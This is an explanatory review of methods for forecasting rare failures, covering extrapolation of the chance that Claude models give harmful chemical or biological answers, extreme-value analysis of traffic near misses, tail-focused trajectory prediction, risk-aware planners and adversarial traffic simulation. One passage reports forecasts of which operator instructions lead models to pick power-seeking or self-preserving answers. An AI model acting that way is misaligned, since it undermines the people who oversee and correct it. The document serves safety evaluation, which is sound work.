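Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested its Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions. In most experiments they measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, or of a key word in it, because they could compute this directly from the model's probabilities. They compared the fitted line with a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows their average errors in the logarithm, converted into factors.

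| Forecast | Requests in the test | Requests in the deployment | Error of the fitted line | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest p of any request | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of requests with p above a set level | 100–1,000 | – | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 20-fold | 300-fold |

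Errors of 20-fold or 50-fold are large, but a few very inaccurate forecasts seem to account for much of the average error, since 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of 10. The share was 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The fitted line underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, so the baseline would more often give a company false reassurance.

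In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 requests and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%.

They also forecast which instructions from a business customer might lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline.

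The largest jump they tested was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion in use is a millionfold jump. They argue that the larger jump takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

### Do near misses and crashes have the same causes?

In most near misses somebody reacts in time, whereas many crashes happen because somebody doesn't, as in Tempe, where the operator was looking at her phone. If the recorded near misses all involve attentive drivers, a curve fitted to them describes how close attentive drivers come to each other and may not predict crashes caused by inattention.

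In the junction example, suppose the fitted shape is −0.2, which gives 2.6 contacts per million encounters. If one encounter in 10,000 also involves a driver looking away, and a tenth of those end in contact, these encounters add 10 contacts per million. The 10,000 recorded encounters would include about one such driver, far too few to affect the fit.

A crash must pass through the same short times to collision as a near miss because, as Jiao and colleagues put it, every collision is a conflict until the moment it becomes unavoidable. This is a reason to extrapolate from near misses, but the fraction that turn into crashes may still differ between distracted and attentive drivers. Recording the driver's attention and including it in the model would help, though the two studies by Anis and colleagues used only vehicle movements and road layout.

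This objection is weaker for language models, because the elicitation probability is itself the probability of the failure, whereas a short time-to-collision (TTC) is only a sign that a failure may be near. The weakest assumption in that setting is that the key word or specific answer is a good proxy for real harm.

### Thresholds, blocks and changing conditions

Choosing a threshold involves the same compromise as choosing how many extreme values to use in the Hill estimator. In the junction example with ξ = 0, lowering the limit from 1 metre to 0.5 metres would leave about 16 of the 200 encounters. Engineers can check their choice by estimating ξ again at stricter thresholds. If the generalised Pareto curve fits beyond one threshold, it should fit beyond any stricter one with the same ξ, so an estimate that keeps changing is a warning sign.

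The Miami study by Anis and colleagues uses blocks partly to avoid a subjective threshold, but block length is also a choice, and earlier traffic studies used blocks of up to 20 minutes. Both studies also kept only pairs that came within 3 seconds of a projected collision, which is a threshold in practice. Each block covers one pair over a few seconds. This falls far short of the large set of independent values that the theory assumes, because successive readings are nearly identical and the same car can appear in several pairs.

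Jiao and colleagues fit the whole distribution, which needs no threshold but lets the ordinary cases determine the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues used this approach as a baseline for language-model scores, and its errors were much larger than those of a line fitted to the ten highest scores.

The theory also assumes that conditions stay the same. Letting μ and σ vary with speed and acceleration, as in the Waymo study, relaxes this assumption for the variables included in the model, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. The Argoverse 2 dataset was designed to favour busy and unusual scenes, so the Miami estimates apply to such scenes and not to average traffic.

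Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probability after release and updating the forecast, which would catch gradual changes better than a sudden new kind of attack.

### The shape parameter

Estimates of ξ can be unstable, as published fits show. For the two Phoenix sites in the Waymo study, the simplest model gave ξ = −0.546. The fitted curve ends only 0.02 seconds past the point of contact and implies that about 1 in 2,000 near misses would result in contact. Adding speeds and accelerations improved the fit and changed ξ to 0.015. Because this value is positive, the new curve has no limit.

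For vehicles at the Miami junctions, ξ was −0.305 when all junctions shared the same parameters. When the parameters could vary by junction, ξ averaged −0.684, with a 95% interval from −1.31 to −0.31. If speeds and distances enter the model as differences from their averages, as the fitted values suggest, the curve from the second fit ends at a TTC of about 1.1 seconds for an average encounter. The predicted chance of a crash in such an encounter is then zero, and all the predicted risk comes from encounters with higher closing speeds or smaller gaps.

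One remedy is to estimate fewer shape parameters. The Miami study doesn't let ξ vary with speed or road layout, because letting it vary often makes the estimates unstable. Jones and colleagues go further and assume a Gumbel tail, which fixes ξ at 0 for their scores. In the junction example, fixing ξ at 0 narrows the interval from 22–284 contacts per million to about 60–250. But if the true ξ were −0.1, which 200 close encounters can't rule out, the true rate would be 47 per million, and the narrower interval would exclude it.

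## What has been shown for autonomous driving

Crashes on public roads are the most direct evidence of whether a self-driving car is safe, but severe crashes take a very long time to accumulate, since human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. Injuries and airbag deployments are far more common, so a fleet can show an improvement in those much sooner.

Waymo has published the best-known comparison of its driverless taxis with human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driverless miles up to January 2025. The team counted the taxis' crashes from the reports that US regulators require, and compared them with human crash rates for the same kinds of vehicle, road and location. The taxis had significantly lower crash rates at all three severities tested: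 any reported injury, airbag deployment, and suspected serious injury or worse.

The number of events limits how finely these results can be divided. For collisions with other vehicles at junctions, injury crashes were 96% lower (interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% lower (interval 76% to 98%). Serious injuries are much rarer, so they support an overall comparison better than one by crash type. Minor injuries are more common, but the human rate for them depends on a correction for crashes that drivers don't report to the police.

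The 56.7 million miles driven are too few to support any conclusion about deaths. At the human rate, about 0.57 fatal crashes would be expected over that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 57% chance of no fatal crash, and a fleet with twice the human rate would still have a 32% chance. A fleet with half the human rate would need to drive about 2 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing an improvement at 95% confidence.

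Road data also reflect the performance of the whole car, so they can't show how much a better planner or a better predictor of other road users contributed. Researchers therefore test those parts separately, mostly on recordings and in simulation.

### Predicting rare movements

A trajectory predictor takes a few seconds or less of a road user's movement and outputs several possible paths for the next few seconds. Researchers usually score only the path closest to the real one. The average error is the mean distance between the two paths, and the endpoint error is the distance between their final positions.

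Four recent papers try to reduce these errors in the tail. All four rest on recorded traffic, but they define the tail differently:

- Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AMD*, use three definitions: the cases with the largest prediction errors, the cases with the lowest time to collision, and abrupt manoeuvres such as sharp lane changes. They tested on nuScenes, a driving dataset, and ETH/UCY, which contains pedestrians.
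- Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, keep the same datasets and a similar three-way definition. An older predictor, Trajectron++, determines which cases count as hard to predict.
- Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, describe a method called GALTraj. Its tail consists of the scenes that the model currently predicts badly, so the tail changes during training. The tests used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and Argoverse 2.
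- Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025), in *LongComp*, define the tail as combinations of circumstances that are missing from the training data. They also used the Waymo dataset.

AMD and SAIL work in much the same way. Both make altered copies of recorded paths, for example by shifting them or deleting points, and train the network to give similar movements similar internal representations, with extra emphasis on pairs that are hard to tell apart. Every few rounds of training, they regroup the recordings and use the groups as labels. SAIL's main novelty is that it chooses the alteration for each path based on the path's scores on the three definitions of the tail.

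GALTraj leaves the predictor's design alone and changes its training data:

1. Train the predictor normally for two-thirds of the planned training.
2. In each later round, mark every scene in which the error for at least one road user exceeds a threshold. This is less than 5% of the data.
3. Generate new versions of those scenes with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into plausible traffic step by step. The badly predicted road user stays close to its recorded path, road users that interact with it vary more, and the rest vary freely within traffic rules.
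4. Add the new scenes to the training data, sample them more often than the older ones, and continue.

The table gives errors in metres. For AMD and SAIL, "before" is the best earlier method in each paper's own comparison. For GALTraj, "before" is the same predictor (QCNet) after ordinary training.

| Method and dataset | Hardest 1%, before | Hardest 1%, after | All cases, before | All cases, after |
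|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, nuScenes | 2.50 | 1.66 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| SAIL, nuScenes | 2.22 | 1.58 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| AMD, ETH/UCY | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| SAIL, ETH/UCY | 2.00 | 1.69 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| GALTraj, Waymo | 4.81 | 3.43 | 0.654 | 0.558 |
| GALTraj, Argoverse 2 | 4.47 | 3.76 | 0.545 | 0.524 |

(These are endpoint errors, except that GALTraj's figures for the hardest 1% are average errors. The time ahead is 2 seconds on nuScenes and 4.8 seconds on ETH/UCY, so the rows for different datasets aren't comparable.)

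Methods that reduce errors on hard cases sometimes increase them elsewhere. On the 95% of nuScenes cases outside the hardest 5%, the average error was 0.16 metres for SAIL and 0.18 for AMD, compared with 0.14 for an earlier method. Oversampling the predictor's worst scenes reduced the error on the hardest 1% of the Waymo data from 4.81 to 4.30 but raised the endpoint error over all cases from 0.654 to 0.668. GALTraj reduced both the hard-case error and the overall error.

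SAIL's headline result is a 28.8% lower endpoint error on the hardest 1% of nuScenes cases, but that comparison leaves out AMD. The two papers share lead authors and report the same figures for several older methods, so their results should be comparable. SAIL's endpoint error on the hardest 1% is only about 5% lower than AMD's. On the hardest 5%, AMD has the lower endpoint error, 0.95 against 0.98. SAIL has lower average errors than AMD in every group.

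The reported results show no progress between AMD and SAIL on abrupt manoeuvres. At 4 and 6 seconds ahead, Rao and colleagues report the same errors for SAIL as the AMD paper reports for AMD, to two decimal places, in every category. At 6 seconds, both models have an endpoint error of 1.41 metres for a sharp lane change and 0.78 metres for normal driving.

The definition based on collision risk gives contradictory results. In the AMD paper, the riskiest 1% of cases have an endpoint error of 0.72 metres at 6 seconds, compared with 0.88 metres for all cases. In the SAIL paper, the riskiest 1% have an error of 1.50 metres, and the error for all cases is again 0.88 metres. AMD ranks cases by lowest time to collision and SAIL by highest inverse time to collision, which should select the same cases, so some other detail of the calculation probably differs. A dangerous situation is not always hard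 to predict, for example when one car follows another too closely on a straight road.

The "hardest 1%" is also a flawed measure. If an older model's errors decide which cases count as hard, some cases are included because that model was unlucky on them, so a second model of equal skill would do better on the same cases. Park and colleagues avoid this by calculating, for each model separately, the error that only one case in 1,000 exceeds. It fell from 8.42 to 6.05 metres on the Waymo data and from 7.22 to 5.66 metres on Argoverse 2, so the improvement in the tail holds on that measure.

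### Unfamiliar combinations

LongComp tests how predictors handle combinations of conditions they have seen only separately, such as fast driving on a curve while a vehicle merges from the side. It describes each road user by an "ego" context, which covers its own speed, lane and nearby traffic signs, and a "social" context, which covers the movements of others around it. A clustering algorithm sorts each kind of context into 11 types. Stoler and colleagues then held out the hardest contexts from training, judging difficulty by the errors of a simple constant-motion forecast.

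In the "closed-world" setting, the training data include each context but not the combination. In the "open-world" setting, at least one of the two contexts is new. The errors of MTR, an established predictor, were on average 5.0% higher on held-out cases than on familiar ones in the closed world and 14.7% higher in the open world. These gaps fell to 2.8% and 11.5% with the addition of a set of small modules, which the network combines according to the context, and of an extra output that predicts how difficult the case is.

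Stoler and colleagues measure those smaller gaps against the original model's error on familiar cases, but the new model also improved on familiar cases. In the closed world, its endpoint error was 4.41 metres on familiar combinations and 4.84 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 4.63 and 4.99 for the original. Measured against its own error on familiar cases, the new model's average gap is about 7.2% in the closed world, larger than the original's 5.0%, and about 12.8% in the open world, a little smaller than the original's 14.7%. The new model is more accurate overall, but in the closed world it doesn't seem to generalise any better.

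### From better paths to better probabilities

None of these results shows that better accuracy in the tail produces better failure probabilities. The scores above for AMD, SAIL and GALTraj ignore the probability that the model gave to each path. SAIL predicts 25 paths per case, and its endpoint error is the same whether it gave the correct path a probability of 90% or 0.1%, although a planner would brake at 90% and perhaps not at 0.1%.

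One LongComp score depends on probability, adding (1 − p)² to the endpoint error, where p is the probability the model gives to the closest path. Subtracting the endpoint errors from the published scores shows that this added term is between 0.48 and 0.50 for both the original and the new model, on familiar and unfamiliar combinations. The probabilities therefore hardly changed, and the improvement came almost entirely from the positions of the paths.

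Even a better value on this score wouldn't demonstrate calibration. The score counts only the closest path, so with more than two possible paths, a model can improve its expected score by exaggerating the differences between their probabilities. If the true chances of three paths are 50%, 30% and 20%, the model minimises its expected penalty by stating about 61%, 35% and 3%.

GALTraj might even make the predicted probabilities less accurate. Like oversampling, it trains the model on scenes with unusual movements much more often than they occur in real traffic. The published tests don't measure this effect. The generator also applies a rule that keeps road users from colliding, so the predictor can learn about unusual driving from the new scenes, but not about crashes.

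None of the four papers tests whether a car that drives with the improved predictor has fewer collisions. Park and colleagues leave planning to future work. Prediction error is also a poor measure of safety. If the car ahead is 50 metres away, misplacing it by a metre along its lane hardly matters, but misplacing it by a metre sideways could put it in the wrong lane. Both mistakes add the same amount to the score.

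### Why planners overstate risk

A planner is the software that chooses the car's path. Many planners use a chance constraint, which limits the predicted probability of a collision. This limit is meaningful only if the predicted probability is roughly right.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) cites several studies in which collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed. Part of that gap is harmless, because a planner allowed a 5% risk will often find a path with a 1% risk, and its collision rate will then be below the limit even if every prediction is right. But the gap can also come from overestimating the risk, which can happen in several ways.

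Some planners simplify each vehicle's shape to a circle that encloses it, because checking whether two circles overlap is quick. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the circle has a radius of about 2.4 metres. Two such cars side by side in adjacent lanes, with their centres 3.5 metres apart, have a 1.7-metre gap between them, but their circles overlap. The planner would calculate that a collision is certain even though both cars are driving normally.

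Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, reduce this error by covering each vehicle with several smaller circles. With three circles per car, the radius falls to about 1.2 metres, and the cars in the example no longer touch. The circles still enclose the whole vehicle, so if the uncertainty about the other vehicle's position is correct, the calculated collision probability can be too high but never too low. Tolksdorf and colleagues chose this because underestimating the probability is more dangerous than overestimating it.

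Planners can also overstate risk by adding it up over time. Suppose a planner looks 40 steps ahead, and at each step there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian is in the way. If the pedestrian is standing still, being in the way at each step is almost the same event, so the total risk is close to 1%, but adding the 40 chances gives 40%. Planners can also overstate risk by assuming that nobody reacts, because pedestrians step aside and the car itself will replan many times before it reaches them.

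### Weighing collisions by severity

Tolksdorf and colleagues define risk as expected severity, so a 1% chance of a crash with severity 10 counts the same as a 0.1% chance of one with severity 100. Because each circle covers a particular part of a car, the method can assign a different severity to each pair of circles, such as the front of one car against the side of another. The planner's decision therefore accounts for severity, which the training loss of an ordinary failure predictor ignores.

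The evidence is five calculated collisions between two vehicles: one head-on, one rear-end and three from the side. The vehicles travel at constant speed and pass through each other. At first contact, the risk value was 2.0 × 10⁵ in the head-on case and 1.5 × 10⁵ in the rear-end case. Both values are outputs of the assumed severity formula. The cases show how the method behaves, but they can't show whether its values match injuries in real crashes.

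The formula in the example would make a planner give too much weight to gentle bumps on a motorway and too little to head-on crashes. When a car at speed v₁ hits the back of another at speed v₂, the formula makes severity proportional to v₁² − v₂². The energy lost when two cars collide and stick together is instead proportional to the square of their closing speed, which here is (v₁ − v₂)². At 30 and 29 metres per second, the formula gives 59, while the closing speed squared is 1. For a head-on collision at 15 metres per second each, the formula uses v₁² + v₂², which is 450, while the closing speed squared is 900. Tolksdorf and colleagues present the formula as one possible choice, and their method accepts others.

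### How extra uncertainty can make a plan look safe

Past a certain point, overstating the uncertainty about where people will be makes dangerous plans look safe, even though it seems cautious. This effect is known as probability dilution.

Suppose a robot passing a pedestrian touches them if their centres are less than 0.8 metres apart sideways. The pedestrian's predicted sideways position follows a bell curve. One plan heads straight for the most likely position, and the other passes 2 metres to the side of it.

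| Standard deviation of the prediction | Collision probability, heading straight at the pedestrian | Collision probability, passing 2 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 95% | 0.13% |
| 1 m | 58% | 11% |
| 2 m | 31% | 19% |
| 5 m | 13% | 12% |
| 20 m | 3.2% | 3.2% |

With a limit of 5%, the planner makes the right choice when the standard deviation is 0.4 metres. Between 1 and 5 metres it rejects both plans, so the robot stops even though it has a safe way past. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. At 20 metres it accepts both plans, because the pedestrian's predicted position is spread so widely that little probability remains in any one place, including where the robot is going.

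Serfling and colleagues looked for these effects in a physics simulation of a small wheeled robot in a corridor 6 metres wide, with pedestrians walking past it and across its path. Twenty times a second, the planner generated 400 variations of its current plan, estimated the collision probability of each, and combined them, giving more weight to those that scored better. The researchers deliberately made the uncertainty in the robot's estimated position, or in the pedestrians' predicted positions, too small or too large.

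The table gives the results in the most crowded scene. "Time in collision" is the share of time steps in which the robot is less than 0.8 metres from a person.

| Uncertainty about pedestrians | Uncertainty about the robot's own position | Runs that reached the goal | Average predicted risk | Time in collision | Observed / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 0.09% | 4.82% | about 54 |
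| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 0.04% | 5.31% | about 130 |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 1.59% | 4.06% | 2.6 |
| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 0.76% | 4.83% | 6.4 |

When the uncertainty about pedestrians was already too large, adding uncertainty about the robot's own position cut the success rate from 95.4% to 67.3%. The average predicted risk halved, and the robot's speed rose from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second. Serfling and colleagues attribute this to probability dilution. The same addition cut the success rate from 87.7% to 47.3% when the uncertainty about pedestrians was too small. Time in collision changed much less, from 4.06% to 4.83% in the first comparison. Those averages leave out the failed runs, so they may not reflect the worst behaviour.

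The predicted risk was too low in all four settings, and also in the two less crowded scenes, the opposite of the overstatement in the studies the paper cites. One possible reason, based on the published formulas, is that the planner and the evaluation define a collision differently. The planner counts a collision when the pedestrian's centre lies inside a square 0.8 metres wide around the robot. The evaluation counts one when the centres are less than 0.8 metres apart, which is a circle 1.6 metres wide. The circle has about three times the area of the square, so this difference alone could make the predictions roughly three times too low.

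Of the two proper scores, the log score penalised the error much more heavily than the Brier score. With both uncertainties too small, the Brier score was 0.0472, close to the 0.046 for a constant forecast of the average collision rate. The log score was 1.04, about five times the constant forecast's 0.19, because the planner repeatedly gave tiny probabilities to collisions that then happened. The best setting had a log score of 0.127, which was better than the constant forecast's.

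These scores cover only the next time step, a twentieth of a second ahead. A planner needs reliable probabilities over the next few seconds to have time to avoid a pedestrian. The experiment used a simulated robot, and Serfling and colleagues plan tests on physical robots. A comparable check for a car would need far more data, since cars collide much less often than the robot did.

### Testing with traffic trained to cause trouble

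Testers can observe rare crashes sooner by making the surrounding traffic more dangerous. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. In their simulation, the background cars normally follow a model of human driving. At critical moments, a trained neural network raises the chance that a background car makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in sharply. Importance-sampling weights then correct for the increased frequency of these manoeuvres.

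Suppose that at a certain kind of moment, human drivers cut in 0.1% of the time and the trained car cuts in 10% of the time, and that the self-driving car crashes in 5% of cut-ins. In ordinary traffic, one such moment in 20,000 ends in a crash, compared with one in 200 in the test. Each test crash is given a weight of 0.1/10, or 0.01, so the estimated crash rate is still one in 20,000, but crashes happen 100 times as often in the test.

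A drive contains thousands of decisions, and their importance weights multiply, as they do over the tokens of a long language-model answer. Changing behaviour only at critical moments keeps the weight of every other decision at exactly 1.

The same idea makes the training possible. Background cars learn nothing about causing a crash from uneventful driving, so "dense" learning removes those moments from the training record and joins the critical ones together. The reward for causing a crash then reaches the decisions that led to it.

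Feng and colleagues report that the trained traffic speeds up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. If the same factors applied to fatal crashes, the 300 million crash-free miles needed to match the human rate would fall to between 3,000 and 300,000. They tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated vehicles. This is stronger evidence than simulation alone, because the car's brakes, steering and planning software were real.

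This evidence is still weaker than evidence from public roads. The other vehicles were simulated, so the tests couldn't show whether the car's cameras and other sensors would miss a real vehicle. The corrected crash rate also depends on the model of human traffic: if the model makes cut-ins half as common as they really are, every weight for a cut-in is half what it should be.

### Generating scenarios from human crashes

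A network that learns hostile driving from a reward may produce crashes that real drivers would rarely cause. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from recorded human crashes instead. Its method, CRAG, uses a motion predictor trained on large amounts of normal driving and a separate model trained only on risky cases.

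The separate model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. The input is seven numbers that describe one background vehicle relative to the self-driving car: two for relative position, two for relative heading, one for the difference in speed and one for each vehicle's speed. After training, each region of the compressed space corresponds to a type of risky situation.

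The simulation starts with normal traffic and checks for risk factors as it runs. When it finds one, it adjusts the motion predictor's parameters until the predicted movements fall in a chosen region of the compressed space. The vehicle then drifts from normal driving into a dangerous situation, such as an unsafe merge, and the run stops if a collision follows. The predictor keeps most of what it learned from normal driving, so even a small number of crashes can help considerably. CalNF, the method behind the Southwest Airlines analysis, uses normal data in a similar way.

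Lu and colleagues report that CRAG produces more diverse scenarios than existing methods. The result comes from simulation, with human crash records as the source data. Human crashes may be a poor guide to how a self-driving car fails. The car doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, but it may misread a reflection or an unusual trailer, and human crash records are unlikely to include such failures.

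As described, CRAG also can't estimate a crash rate. It switches to risky behaviour when the simulation detects a risk factor, without calculating how often real traffic would make the same change. Feng and colleagues' weights provide that information for their hostile manoeuvres.
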